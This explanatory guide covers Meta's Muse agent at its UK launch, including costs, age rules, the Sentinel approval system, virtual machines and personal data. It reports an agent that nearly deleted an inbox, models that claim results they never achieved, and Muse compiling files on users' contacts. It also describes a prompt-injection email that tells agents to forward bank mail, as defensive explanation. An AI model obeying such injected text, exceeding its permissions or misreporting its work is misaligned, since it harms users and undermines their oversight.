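# Meta's Muse personal AI agent in the UK: the launch of November 2026

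## What Meta launched in the UK

Muse is a personal AI agent made by Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending an email or buying something, as well as answer questions. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and opened it to adults in the UK on Tuesday 24 November. People can use it in an app for iPhone or Android, on the web at muse.ai, or inside WhatsApp, where giving it a job works much like messaging a friend. The basic service is free.

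Meta announced the launch in a post titled "Introducing Muse in the UK: A Personal AI Agent You Control". *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the post's opening lines, which list household jobs: the Christmas shopping, a cheaper energy deal, the school calendar, and a holiday itinerary put together from travel Reels (short videos) the user has saved. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (Faisal, 2026) adds chasing a refund, and reports that Meta plans to bring Muse to its AI glasses in the months ahead. Meta also named UK companies it is working with, including Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Argos, Currys and easyJet. Customers can connect an existing account to Muse at some of these companies, while at others Muse navigates the company's website.

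Meta made bigger claims at the American launch. It wrote in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that Muse can fill in forms, negotiate on a person's behalf, and plan and work through a long-term goal. Muse also stores details that the user mentioned only once and bases suggestions on them. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or bring up a friend's dietary restrictions before the user sends dinner invitations. Meta gave selling a car for more and lowering a bill as examples of the benefits. It included no figures for either, such as how often Muse lowers a bill or by how much, so the list is best read as tasks Muse will attempt.

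### The same errand, given to a chatbot and to an agent

Suppose a parent needs a pair of football boots in a child's size 4, delivered before a birthday on Saturday.

A chatbot answers the request with text that lists a few suitable models and a rough price range, perhaps with some links and a tip about fit. Many chatbots can search the web, so the answer may well be up to date. The parent still has to open the shops' websites, two of which have sold out of size 4, read the delivery terms, fill a basket, type in an address and pay. If the chatbot was wrong about the stock, the parent finds out on the shop's page and has lost a few minutes.

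Given the same request, Muse opens the shops' pages in a browser that runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, not on the parent's phone, so the parent can close the app while it works. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) describes a similar request, for a particular pair of shoes in time for a birthday, and lists the steps that Muse can take alone: checking sizes, comparing delivery estimates and preparing an order. Muse stops at the checkout, where the parent can accept or refuse the proposed order. Meta says that the user must approve each purchase before any money is spent, even if they have already connected the shop and saved a way to pay.

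So the parent does less searching and more checking, and the checking matters more than before because a mistake can get further before a person sees it. GeekRadar gives the example of shoes in the wrong size at the correct price, where the total still looks believable. Someone who only glances at the total before tapping "approve" has checked the detail least likely to be wrong. The item, size, seller and delivery date need to be checked before approval, while a mistake can still be fixed by editing the basket instead of arranging a return.

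An agent also needs more access to its user's accounts before it can start. A chatbot can suggest boots from the question alone, but Muse has to read the school's emails to sort out a school calendar, and send mail in the parent's name to reply to one. Meta treats reading and sending as separate permissions. An agent can also keep working after the conversation ends. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots, although it looks like an ordinary text thread on the screen. A request to keep looking for a gift may still be running days after the user typed it.

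### Muse Spark, the model underneath

Muse is the agent, and Muse Spark is the AI model it runs on, which interprets a request and works out the next step. Meta also uses Muse Spark in other products, including Meta AI, its general assistant, which it rebuilt around the model and put into its smart glasses. Someone who has chatted with Meta AI in recent months has therefore probably used Muse Spark, even if they have never used the agent.

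Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research group, released the first version on 8 April 2026 and announced it in *Introducing Muse Spark*. It was Meta's first new AI model in a year. Meta had let anyone download its earlier Llama models, but not this one. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the April model led on some health tests and on some that mix text with images, but fell short in coding and in agentic work, the long, multi-step tasks using tools that Meta's planned personal agent would need to do.

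Meta worked on that weakness in later versions. On 9 July it released Muse Spark 1.1, a model built for agentic tasks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* reports major gains in using software tools and operating a computer. For version 1.2, Meta put more of the training effort into coding, and it released the model together with Muse Code, a coding agent. Version 1.3 followed on 2 September, six days before the Muse personal agent launched in the US.

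Much of what Meta changed in Muse Spark 1.3 affects errands like the football boots. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) says the company trained the model to ask a question when a request is ambiguous, turn to the user when it gets stuck, and confirm before taking an action with real consequences. Meta also worked on a common failure in which a model hits an obstacle and then reports a result it never achieved. The new model is also better at matching each message to the right task in long, untidy conversations where a user interrupts one task to ask about another. This may matter more to Muse's users than any test score, because Muse puts all sorts of jobs into one chat. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, told Axios that the usability improvements would help with the personal agents that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been describing to investors (*Meta debuts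 Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

Training a model to confirm before acting makes it more likely to do so but does not guarantee it. In Muse, a separate system called Sentinel also checks each proposed action, so the user does not rely on the model's training alone.

Meta does not give a version number for the model inside Muse. At the US launch it wrote only that Muse ran on "Meta's most capable model to date", built for agentic work. Version 1.3 was then less than a week old and fits that description. Meta appears to have released no higher-numbered version since, so the UK service most likely runs on 1.3 or a variant of it. The one later release, on 15 October, was an open model. *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* records that Zuckerberg had said, when the first Muse Spark came out, that the family would include open models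 in future. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents a model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download, though using Muse on a phone does not require it. The model has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and can run on a top-end Apple desktop computer.

Meta published a scorecard comparing Muse Spark 1.3 with its predecessor and two competitors, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5, both on their most powerful settings. It covers agentic tasks, coding, following instructions and handling very long documents. Wang told Axios that the model is "very competitive with frontier models". The clearest gains are over Meta's own earlier model. *Meta, Muse Spark 1.3 출시* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch developers' forum, reports that the score for finding the relevant passage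 in a text of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) rose from 55.5 to 98.1 between versions. On the same coding jobs, the new model made about 20 per cent fewer calls to outside tools and used about 25 per cent fewer tokens.

The long-text result is more relevant to a personal agent, which may have to find one delivery instruction in weeks of messages. But neither result is much evidence of how well Muse runs errands. The tests measure the model alone, while Muse users get the model plus a browser, a payment system and a set of permissions, working on live shopping sites. The comparison with rivals is also dated, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made major model announcements in the same week that Meta released 1.3, almost three months before the UK launch.

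### Eleven weeks from the US to the UK

Meta launched Muse only in the United States in September, and PPC Land, which covers online advertising, noted that the company gave no launch date for anywhere else. Canada came next. By 9 November Muse was running in both countries, and Ingham (2026) reported in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* that a UK launch was close, that deals with retailers were in place, and that regulators were already warning about risks to consumers. Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November, the week after Australia and exactly eleven weeks after the United States.

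The launch came three days before Black Friday and just ahead of the Christmas shopping season, an obvious time for Meta to introduce software that shops. The timing has drawbacks as well as benefits for new users, because their first tasks for the agent may well be purchases with a deadline, made while prices and stock are changing by the hour. A refund claim or managing a calendar would be an easier first task.

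British users got a slightly fuller product at launch than Americans had in September. At the US launch, Meta offered checkout only through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, and said that Shop Pay, the checkout service of the e-commerce company Shopify, was coming soon. Both worked by the UK launch. The AI glasses, which Meta had also promised "soon" in September, were still unavailable.

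### Was it the first Big Tech agent in the UK?

Writing in Politico, Clifton (2026) called Muse the first AI agent product that a Big Tech company had launched in the UK, in *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK*. Meta made a broader claim in the title of its September post, "The World's First Personal AI Agent Built for Everyone".

SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, said at the US launch that Meta was not the first to create a personal AI agent. *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026), published in Oman Observer, more cautiously described the launch as one of the first times a major technology company had introduced an agent for the mass market. It cited OpenClaw, an agent already popular with developers, as an example of a tool that had not yet become widely used.

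Politico's claim is narrower and holds up better, though it depends on which companies count as Big Tech. The term usually means Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. This excludes OpenAI, which had already launched an agent in the UK. In February 2025, 21 months before Muse, OpenAI gave its top-tier UK subscribers access to Operator, an agent that used a web browser for them.

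Google is the harder case. PPC Land counted Meta as the third large company to send shopping agents to retailers' websites, after Google and Microsoft, which would disprove the claim if either had done so in Britain. But PPC Land made that count at the time of the American launch, and it does not show that either company's agents were operating in Britain. It is also not clear that the products most like Muse's shopping features were available there. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Silicon Santa and the art of outsourcing Christmas shopping* (2026) describes Google's Universal Cart, which gathers products from several shops and tracks their prices, as an October launch in the US. It says OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet was initially open only to American Pro subscribers. Both products also do less of the job than Muse does.

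Muse is probably the first general-purpose agent that one of the five biggest technology companies has offered to ordinary consumers in the UK, though people there could already use other agents.

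## Who can use Muse in the UK and what it costs

Anyone in the UK aged 18 or over can use Muse, and most people will probably pay nothing for it. Meta has said little about how it checks a user's age or what the paid plans cost in pounds.

### Joining

Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so whether someone uses the app, the website or WhatsApp mainly affects how they give it instructions and follow its progress.

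WhatsApp is the quickest way for its existing users to start using Muse, since they have no new app to install. But a message from Muse asking them to confirm a purchase appears among their other chats, where it is easy to miss or to approve in a hurry. The app and the website keep Muse separate from those chats. Axios describes a built-in browser that the user can watch as Muse works, and options to name the agent, give it an avatar and change how it communicates. Web pages are easier to follow on a large screen, so a laptop is a sensible place to try a first purchase. Meta does not appear to have published a comparison of the three versions, but a setting missing from WhatsApp may be in the app.

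Using Muse in WhatsApp requires a WhatsApp account. Meta's American launch post doesn't specify which account people need for the app or website. The most likely option is a Meta account, which the company already uses for its headsets and smart glasses. If so, the UK terms would also exclude adults who are convicted sex offenders or whose earlier account Meta disabled for breaking its rules.

Users choose which services to connect to Muse, so signing up does not by itself give it access to their email or shopping accounts. A cautious user can first try a few tasks that need no private information and decide later whether to connect any accounts.

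### Adults only

Faisal gives the UK minimum age for Muse as 18, and ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported the same limit at the American launch. This is higher than the minimum age for the accounts people are likely to sign in with. Under Meta's UK terms, a 13-year-old can open a Meta account, and a parent can create one for a child aged 10 to 12. WhatsApp's minimum age in the UK is also 13. Having either account therefore doesn't show that someone is an adult, so Meta has to check age separately for Muse, even if it only looks at the date of birth on the account.

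Meta appears not to have explained how it does this. The best guide is Instagram, where Meta starts with the date of birth the user enters. If a user who gave an age under 18 later tries to change it to an adult one, Meta asks for an identity document or a video selfie, from which the company Yoti estimates the user's age. Meta also uses AI to look for signs that a supposedly adult account belongs to a teenager, and moves anyone it judges to be one to a Teen Account, which has tighter settings.

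Muse has no teenage version, so a user whom Meta judged to be under 18 would presumably lose access. An adult whom Meta misjudged could also lose access, perhaps halfway through a return with a deadline. Meta does not appear to have said how that person could appeal, though Instagram users can confirm their age with an identity document or a selfie.

Checks at sign-up also don't control who uses the phone afterwards. If a parent signs in and later hands the phone to a twelve-year-old, Muse is still running on an adult account, and the child can tap "approve". In a household with children, a screen lock is probably more useful than any age check Meta could run.

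Meta does not seem to have given a reason for the age limit. The American service had the same limit from its first day, so British law cannot be the whole explanation. One plausible reason is that Muse buys things. In England and Wales a contract with someone under 18 generally does not bind them, with exceptions such as contracts for necessities, so a shop that sold to a teenager's agent might be unable to enforce the sale. (In Scotland people can generally make binding contracts from 16.) An agent that sends emails in its user's name can also do a teenager more harm than a chatbot that gives a bad answer.

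### The rules on children's data and online safety

If Meta opened Muse to teenagers, UK data protection law would affect the product's design. When an online service relies on consent to use personal data, children aged 13 or over can consent for themselves, but younger children need a parent to consent for them. The Children's Code, a set of 15 standards from the data protection regulator, the Information Commission (ICO), also applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use, even if the provider did not intend them for children.

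Several of those standards would be hard for Muse to meet. Providers should normally leave profiling off unless the user turns it on. They should collect only the data they need for the part of the service the child is knowingly using, and not nudge children into weaker privacy settings. A version for fifteen-year-olds would have to start with much of Muse's memory and its unprompted suggestions turned off, making it far less useful.

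The Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, applies less obviously to Muse. Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines, pornography sites and services where people see each other's posts. But Ofcom said in November 2024 that an AI tool that searches several websites can count as a search service, and Muse may do something similar when it compares shops. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

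A company covered by the Act can conclude that children cannot access its service only if it uses "highly effective" age checks. Estimating age from a face or matching a selfie to photo ID can qualify, but asking users to type in a date of birth does not. Without such checks, the company must consider whether a significant number of children use the service or are likely to be attracted to it. If so, it has to assess the risks to them and protect them from harmful material, such as content that encourages self-harm.

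So a rule that users must be 18 or over does not by itself free Meta from either set of duties. In April 2023 the ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million, a penalty TikTok has contested. The regulator estimated that up to 1.4 million British children under 13 had used the service in 2020, although TikTok's rules barred them. If many teenagers get into Muse by entering a false date of birth, Meta could face the same argument.

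### What the free allowance covers

On the day of the American launch, Mark Zuckerberg posted that Muse would be "free to use for up to 100M tokens per week" (quoted in Samiadjie, 2026, *Meta Muse pricing*). People who needed more could subscribe. Meta does not appear to have announced a separate UK figure, so 100 million is the best available estimate for British users.

Tokens are word fragments. In English, 100 tokens make about 75 words, so the weekly allowance is about 75 million words. That is far more than anyone would type, but an agent uses most of its tokens on reading. At each step of a job, the model typically has to reread the request and a record of what it has done so far, and read the web page it has just opened.

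The football boots errand shows roughly how much the allowance covers. If Muse takes 30 steps to search the shops and fill a basket, each step uses 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and Meta counts both, the errand uses 30 × 20,500 = 615,000 tokens. The allowance would then cover about 160 such errands a week, or 23 a day. These inputs are assumptions, not Meta's figures, and the result depends heavily on them. A harder search, with 100 steps at 50,000 tokens each, would use 5 million tokens, and the allowance would cover only 20 a week.

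A reporter's attempt to use up the free allowance suggests the estimate is about right. In Gizmodo's *Meta’s Muse Let Me Waste a Mind-Boggling Amount of Free Compute*, the reporter asked Muse to redraw a photo in code, compose a tune, build two simple video games and put everything on a website, then add 50 variations on the tune and 50 animations to go with them. Muse then showed usage at 6 per cent of the week's allowance. The total rose to 11 per cent after the reporter asked for a 3-D adventure game, which took several attempts, and an imitation Mac desktop that runs in a browser.

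If that was 11 per cent of 100 million tokens, the nine main requests used an average of about 1.2 million each, and the allowance would cover roughly 80 such requests a week. The last two used nearly as much as the first seven combined. Gizmodo found that repeatedly guiding Muse until it produced something that worked used up tokens quickly. Errands are likely to follow the same pattern, with jobs that Muse has to redo using more tokens than those it gets right first time. The percentages came from Muse's own replies, so their reliability depends on how accurately it reports its usage, and they are for building games, which is very different from shopping.

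Jobs that repeat in the background are more likely to exhaust the allowance. If a user asks Muse to check the price of a coat every hour, and each check takes 50,000 tokens (again an assumption), the 168 checks in a week would use 8.4 million tokens, or about 8 per cent of the allowance. Twelve such jobs would use all of it. Checking once a day would use about a third of 1 per cent per job, and is frequent enough for most purchases.

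Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told Axios that the "vast majority of users" should be able to do what they need within the free tier. This is believable, because someone who gives Muse a few errands a day would stay well below the limit on any of the estimates above. But Wang had an obvious interest in saying it, and he said it on launch day, before Meta could have seen how the public would use Muse. In its launch post, Meta made the slightly weaker promise that Muse is free for "most of what people need".

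### The paid plans

Americans who want to do more with Muse can pay $20 or $100 a month. Wang told Axios that the subscriptions were a way for "real power users" to help cover the cost of the computing they use. Zuckerberg did not say in his post how many tokens either plan includes, so it is hard to judge whether the $100 plan is worth five times as much.

Meta appears not to have announced prices in pounds. Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026) gives expected prices in India of 1,799 rupees a month for the Power plan and 8,999 for the Max plan, though Meta had not confirmed either figure. Both are about 90 times the US price in dollars, so they look like the US prices converted into rupees and rounded, which hints that Meta might set UK prices the same way.

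If Meta did the same in Britain, the plans would cost about £15 and £75 before tax, at an assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound. American prices usually exclude sales tax, but UK consumer prices must include VAT, which at 20 per cent would bring the plans to roughly £18 and £90. These are estimates, and Muse shows the actual price before the user subscribes. UK consumers who sign up online generally have 14 days to cancel, though they may have to pay for what they have used in that time.

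New users have little reason to pay, because the subscriptions seem mainly to buy more use and few people will know how much they need until they have tried Muse for a week or two. They can ask Muse how much of their allowance they have used and when it resets, as Gizmodo's reporter did. Anyone close to the limit with an urgent job to finish could pause background tasks before considering a subscription.

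The free allowance may not stay this large. Gizmodo expects the pricing to change eventually. It links the allowance to Meta's spending on data centres, citing an April projection of $145 billion in capital expenditure for 2026. Muse carries no advertising, but Wang told Axios that Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce, so it could make money from what people buy through Muse as well as from subscriptions.

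## How Muse carries out a task and when it asks for approval

Muse turns a request into a plan, carries it out using connected accounts or its own browser, and then returns a result or asks a question. It can do most of the reading and searching without interrupting the user. Meta says it stops to ask for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

### A refund claim, step by step

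Suppose a customer posted a £60 coat back to an online shop on 2 November and still has no refund at the end of the month. They give Muse the name of the shop and ask it to get the money back. Going by Meta's descriptions of the product, the job would run roughly like this, though Muse may take the steps in a different order:

1. Muse makes a plan. It needs to find the order and proof of the return, read the shop's refund terms, contact the shop and wait for an answer. If the customer returned two coats, Muse should ask which one they mean.
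2. Muse looks for the order. If the customer has connected their email and allowed Muse to read it, Muse can search for the order confirmation and the courier's receipt without asking again. Otherwise it has to ask for access, or the customer can paste in the details and keep the inbox private.
3. Muse opens the shop's website in its browser to read the refund terms. To see the order itself it needs the customer's account, so the customer may have to connect that account or sign in through Muse's browser.
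4. Muse drafts an email to the shop with the order number, the date of the return and the amount due. It then asks the customer to approve the email before sending it.
5. The customer closes the app, and Muse keeps checking for a reply.
6. The shop answers. If it wants a copy of the courier's receipt, Muse needs approval for a second email. If it offers a £60 voucher instead of the money, Muse should put the offer to the customer.
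7. Muse reports the result.

The customer may spend five minutes on all this over two or three weeks. The most valuable part is reading the first email before Muse sends it, because nobody can take it back afterwards. The customer should check that the email is going to the shop's real address, asks for money rather than an exchange, and mentions the legal deadline. When someone in the UK cancels an online order within the cooling-off period, the shop generally has 14 days to refund them, counted from when it gets the goods back or, if earlier, when the customer provides proof of posting. An email with the courier's receipt attached is therefore much stronger than one asking the shop to look into the matter.

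The final report also needs checking. A shop may write that it has issued a refund days before the money arrives, and Muse can't confirm the payment unless it can see the customer's bank account. The customer can confirm it with a bank statement.

eesel's *What is Meta Muse?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI agents to businesses, quotes an early user with a similar problem. The airline SAS had made a mistake with a booking, and Muse searched through the airline's emails until it found the ones confirming that SAS had reimbursed the user's food costs. The user said they would not otherwise have found the time. This is one person's comment on the forum Hacker News, and it describes Muse finding a refund that the airline had already confirmed. Persuading a reluctant shop to pay is harder.

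### The computer that Muse works on

Meta gives each Muse user their own virtual machine, called Muse Secure VM. A virtual machine is a computer made out of software. One physical server in a data centre can run many of them, each with its own operating system, files and share of the memory, and a program inside one normally cannot access what is inside the others.

Tarek Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gives the fullest account of it in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), which describes a Linux computer with a browser and enough power to run several jobs at once. It holds the user's files and anything else they have given Muse, along with the data and login details for every service they connect. For the refund claim, that would probably include the draft email and a copy of the courier's receipt. The phone app and website connect directly to this machine.

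Meta says that no other user's agent can reach the virtual machine. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, says it is also separate from Meta's regular cloud infrastructure and the user's phone. However, Sheasha writes that Muse sends limited data out of it for inference (running the AI model) and telemetry (technical measurements of how the service is working). Parts of the customer's emails presumably leave the machine whenever Muse Spark has to interpret them.

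SiliconANGLE reported that Meta could technically look inside a Secure VM, although its policy forbids this. The policy evidently has exceptions, because Meta allows itself access where it needs this to run, protect or support Muse, according to The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition* (2026). In September Meta promised a stricter version for later in the year, Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. The standard version relies on Meta's policy rather than encryption to limit the company's access. WIRED reported that Meta developed Confidential VM with Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, and will let selected security firms audit the source code.

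Inside each virtual machine, Meta puts a second barrier between the agent and the systems that guard it. Muse and its tools run in what Sheasha calls a runtime cell, which has its own file system. An attacker who gained control of root, Linux's all-powerful administrator account, inside the cell would have only an ordinary user's powers outside it. The login details are outside the cell, and eesel explains that Muse handles stand-in tokens for them and never receives the real passwords, even those that the user types into its browser. A malicious web page that took control of Muse could not simply read the customer's shop password, though it might still try to misuse the account while Muse was signed in.

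According to GeekRadar, users can watch the browser session, take it over or stop the task. Taking over is useful when the shop texts a security code to the customer's phone, or when Muse selects the wrong option on a returns form, such as "refund" instead of "exchange". Stopping a task does not undo the steps Muse has already completed.

Muse keeps a log of its actions and permissions, so users can review work it did while they were away. Meta calls this a complete audit trail and says it also lists what Muse plans to do next. A customer who wants to know whether Muse contacted the shop should check the log or their own sent mail before relying on Muse's summary in the chat. More technical users can also open the machine's system files and read the standing instructions that Muse follows. eesel quotes one, who says they are no fan of Meta, praising how easy this was.

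### Sentinel

If an action would affect the outside world, Muse can only propose it. Sentinel, a separate system on the same virtual machine, then allows the action, blocks it or sends it to the user.

Meta has trained the model to confirm before acting, but does not rely on that training alone. An AI model receives both its user's instructions and the contents of an email as text, and can mistake one for the other. The reply about the coat, for example, could come from a fraudster and contain hidden instructions for any AI agent to forward the customer's bank emails to another address. This is called prompt injection. If Muse alone judged what was allowed, the text that led it to propose forwarding the emails could also lead it to approve doing so. Sentinel runs outside the cell, and Sheasha writes that Muse cannot override it. Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may already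 be under attack. David Singleton of Meta told WIRED that, for a related reason, the company keeps untrusted web data separate from the part of the system that acts.

Meta had published the reasoning almost a year earlier, in October 2025, as a guideline for developers called the Agents Rule of Two. It names three properties that are dangerous in combination:

- The agent reads material from sources it cannot trust.
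- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may have any two of these in one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. Muse needs all three for the refund claim as soon as it reads a stranger's email in a private inbox and writes back. Its request for approval of the reply follows from Meta's own rule.

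eesel writes that Sentinel controls two things: actions in connected accounts, and every network request that tries to leave the virtual machine. As SiliconANGLE describes the process, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that covers the proposed action, and notifies the user if it finds none. The refund claim would probably produce all three outcomes, if the customer also asked for a replacement coat and something went wrong along the way.

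| Proposed action | Likely outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open the shop's public returns page | Allow | Low risk, with nothing private in the request |
| Search a connected inbox for the order | Allow | The customer has given Muse read access |
| Email the shop | Ask the user | Meta treats sending email as a sensitive action |
| Submit a returns form containing the order details | Ask the user | The request carries private data |
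| Buy a replacement coat | Ask the user | Every purchase needs its own approval |
| Send an email when the customer has allowed only reading | Block, or ask for wider access | The action goes beyond the permission |
| Connect to a protected internal address | Block | Attackers use such requests to reach hidden systems |

Meta explicitly states the rules on emails and purchases. The other rows are inferences from published descriptions of Sentinel, and Muse may behave differently on a particular site.

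The row about the returns form depends on a feature that eesel calls "tainted egress" tracking, where egress means outgoing traffic. A monitor in the core of the operating system records when a request has touched the user's private data, and that request then loses any automatic permission. Muse might therefore search a shop's website for coats without asking, but have to ask before typing an order number from the inbox into the same site. This makes sense as a defence because a thief who wants private data has to get it out of the machine, though it can look inconsistent to a user.

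According to eesel, work stops when Sentinel needs an answer from the user, and the request appears in the app's own interface, outside the conversation with Muse. The user's answer goes straight to Sentinel, so a hijacked agent could not forge approval by writing "the customer has agreed" in the chat. It is less clear how this works in WhatsApp, so someone who uses Muse there could open the app to approve anything important.

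Sentinel is one of several defences. Sheasha describes a separate set of models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injections and other threats. The Rundown AI notes that Meta acknowledges prompt injection is an unsolved problem. Sheasha also says that Muse will make mistakes.

Many of those mistakes will not be the kind Sentinel is meant to stop. If Muse misreads the order and asks the right shop for £16 instead of £60, the email goes to a legitimate address and contains nothing the shop shouldn't see, so only the customer is likely to notice the error.

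### Memory and background work

When handling a refund claim, Muse might not need to ask about vouchers if it remembers from an earlier conversation that the customer never accepts them. However, it could also use an outdated address from memory. Users can tell Muse to forget particular things, but only if they realise it has remembered them. It is safer to include important details, such as where to send a replacement, in the request itself.

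Meta has continued to work on memory since the US launch. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, describes two models that the company presented in October. Their Active Memory feature carries context from one conversation to the next, and Active Focus helps them try another approach when the first one fails. Meta does not appear to have said that the Muse agent uses either model. If the agent later does, users may find it more persistent. That would be useful when a shop's returns form crashes, but less welcome when the shop has refused a return and the customer wants to drop the matter.

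Background work depends on the virtual machine staying on. Sheasha mentions scheduled jobs, which run at set times, and subagents, additional agents that each handle part of a task. For the coat, a scheduled job might check the inbox every morning while a subagent reads the shop's terms. Any message either one tries to send still has to go through Sentinel.

A recurring job can also sit in a Muse Space, a place for ongoing tasks outside the chat, where users can easily forget about the job. To avoid this, they can give Muse an end date, for example by asking it to check for a reply every day until 14 December, then stop and report.

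The opposite risk is leaving an approval request unanswered. Muse waits when Sentinel requires an answer, so a customer who misses the notification may come back after a week to find that nothing has happened. If the shop had given them seven days to send the courier's receipt, they could lose the refund. It is safer to keep Muse's notifications on for any job with a deadline.

### Changing how much Muse can do alone

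New users start with no connected accounts, and Muse needs their approval for sensitive actions. They can give Muse more freedom in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The user decides which services Muse can access and what it can do in each. For example, they might let it read email but not send it. Separately, Muse's autonomy determines how much it can do with that access before it has to ask. Even if the user lets Muse send email, by default they must still approve each message before it is sent.

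Axios reported at the American launch that users can limit a permission to a single task, service or transaction, or to a period of time. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) also describes time-limited permissions, and reports that Muse can carry out low-risk work freely but stops before anything consequential. These limits are more useful than an on-off switch because the customer with the missing refund, for example, might let Muse correspond with that one shop for two weeks while still approving each email to anyone else. Muse must still ask before every purchase.

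Other companies offer similar choices. *Safety and approvals*, the French AI company Mistral's guide to its own agent, describes an "Always allow" switch for each function. Mistral suggests turning it on for frequent actions that only read information, and approving deletions and broad changes manually until the user is confident. It also recommends reviewing these choices from time to time. The same approach would suit Muse, particularly for users who connect several accounts in the first week and then forget about them.

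Users can reduce Muse's access or disconnect a service whenever they like. To withdraw from a job completely, they may need to do several things:

- Stop the task itself, including any recurring version in a Space. Closing the app has no effect on it.
- Reduce or disconnect the account that Muse was using.
- Tell Muse to forget anything from that account that it should not keep, since Meta presents forgetting and disconnecting as separate controls.

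Some services also let people cut off an outside app's access through the service itself. Google, for example, lists the apps that can access a user's account and lets the user remove each one. This is a useful backup for someone who cannot open Muse or is unsure whether a change there has taken effect.

### Too many requests or too few

Every approval request takes time, and people who see a lot of them start approving them without reading. Meta's executives discussed this problem with Axios when they launched Muse. Giving an agent too much freedom is also dangerous. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* describes how Meta's director of AI alignment had to stop a different agent from deleting her inbox.

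Researchers documented the habit long before AI agents existed. *Android Permissions* (2012), by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, examined the screens that Android users saw before installing an app, which listed what the app would be able to do. Only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to these screens, and 3 per cent of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

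The more recent evidence on agents comes mainly from programmers. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been sensible, so the figure does not prove that users approved them without reading. But someone who approves 13 requests out of 14 has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

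An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code work without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. That suits programming, where people can usually test a change and undo it, better than a refund claim, where the shop may already have the email by the time the customer steps in.

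Asking the user to approve every action can waste their attention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Muse proposes 40 actions a week and 2 per cent of them are wrong, which is 0.8 errors a week on average. If Muse asks about all 40 and the user reads only a quarter of the requests properly, they catch 0.2 errors. If Muse asks about only the ten riskiest actions and the user reads every request, they also catch 0.2, assuming that errors are equally common among risky and routine actions. But they are interrupted only a quarter as often, and the errors they catch are the ones likely to do the most harm. Someone who read all 40 requests carefully would catch more errors, but few people keep that up for long.

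Meta's default is close to the second approach, since Muse can read and search freely and asks for approval only before actions with consequences. Pogorelec reports that Meta gives similar advice for the Muse Wonder models, recommending human confirmation before irreversible actions. For most people the default is a sensible starting point, with read access only for the accounts a job needs.

Whether to loosen the approval requirement depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Letting Muse send the shop a polite reminder every few days without approval risks little more than embarrassment. Accepting a settlement is riskier because a customer who agrees to a £30 voucher may find it hard to ask for the other £30 later. Muse should have to ask before accepting any settlement, however well it has handled the reminders.

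## What personal data Muse handles and how to limit it

Muse can read whatever its user connects to it, which could be most of their private life. SiliconANGLE lists email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart-home apps. Sheasha adds cars, Instagram and Facebook, and writes that Muse can build its own connector, or link to an outside service, if the service lets other software in. What Muse learns depends on the account:

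- Email typically contains orders, bills and travel plans, as well as everything other people have written to the user.
- A calendar shows where the user will be and with whom, including medical appointments.
- Shopping accounts hold past orders, addresses and bookings.
- Health and fitness apps may record weight, sleep, exercise or menstrual cycles.
- Cars and home devices can reveal when someone is out.
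- Instagram and Facebook hold saved posts, friendships and private messages.

Email needs the most thought because it contains many other kinds of personal data. Someone who connects only their inbox also gives Muse their order confirmations, appointment letters and messages from the bank.

### The notes Muse keeps on people

Muse also writes its own notes about what it reads. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the agent's internal instructions and found that every hour it updates files on the user and on people mentioned in their chats, messages and emails. The files cover how the user met each person, what they have in common, their disputes, and "tensions and alliances" in the group. Muse also tries to work out the user's unstated goals and which kinds of prompt they respond to. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings.

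So a friend who has never used Muse can end up in its files by emailing someone who does. *Meta’s Muse AI files away your friendships, arguments, and secrets* (Bradbury, 2026), written for the security company Malwarebytes, made the same point. Days earlier, *Meta’s Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed WIRED's report that security researchers had found Muse extracting information about users' contacts.

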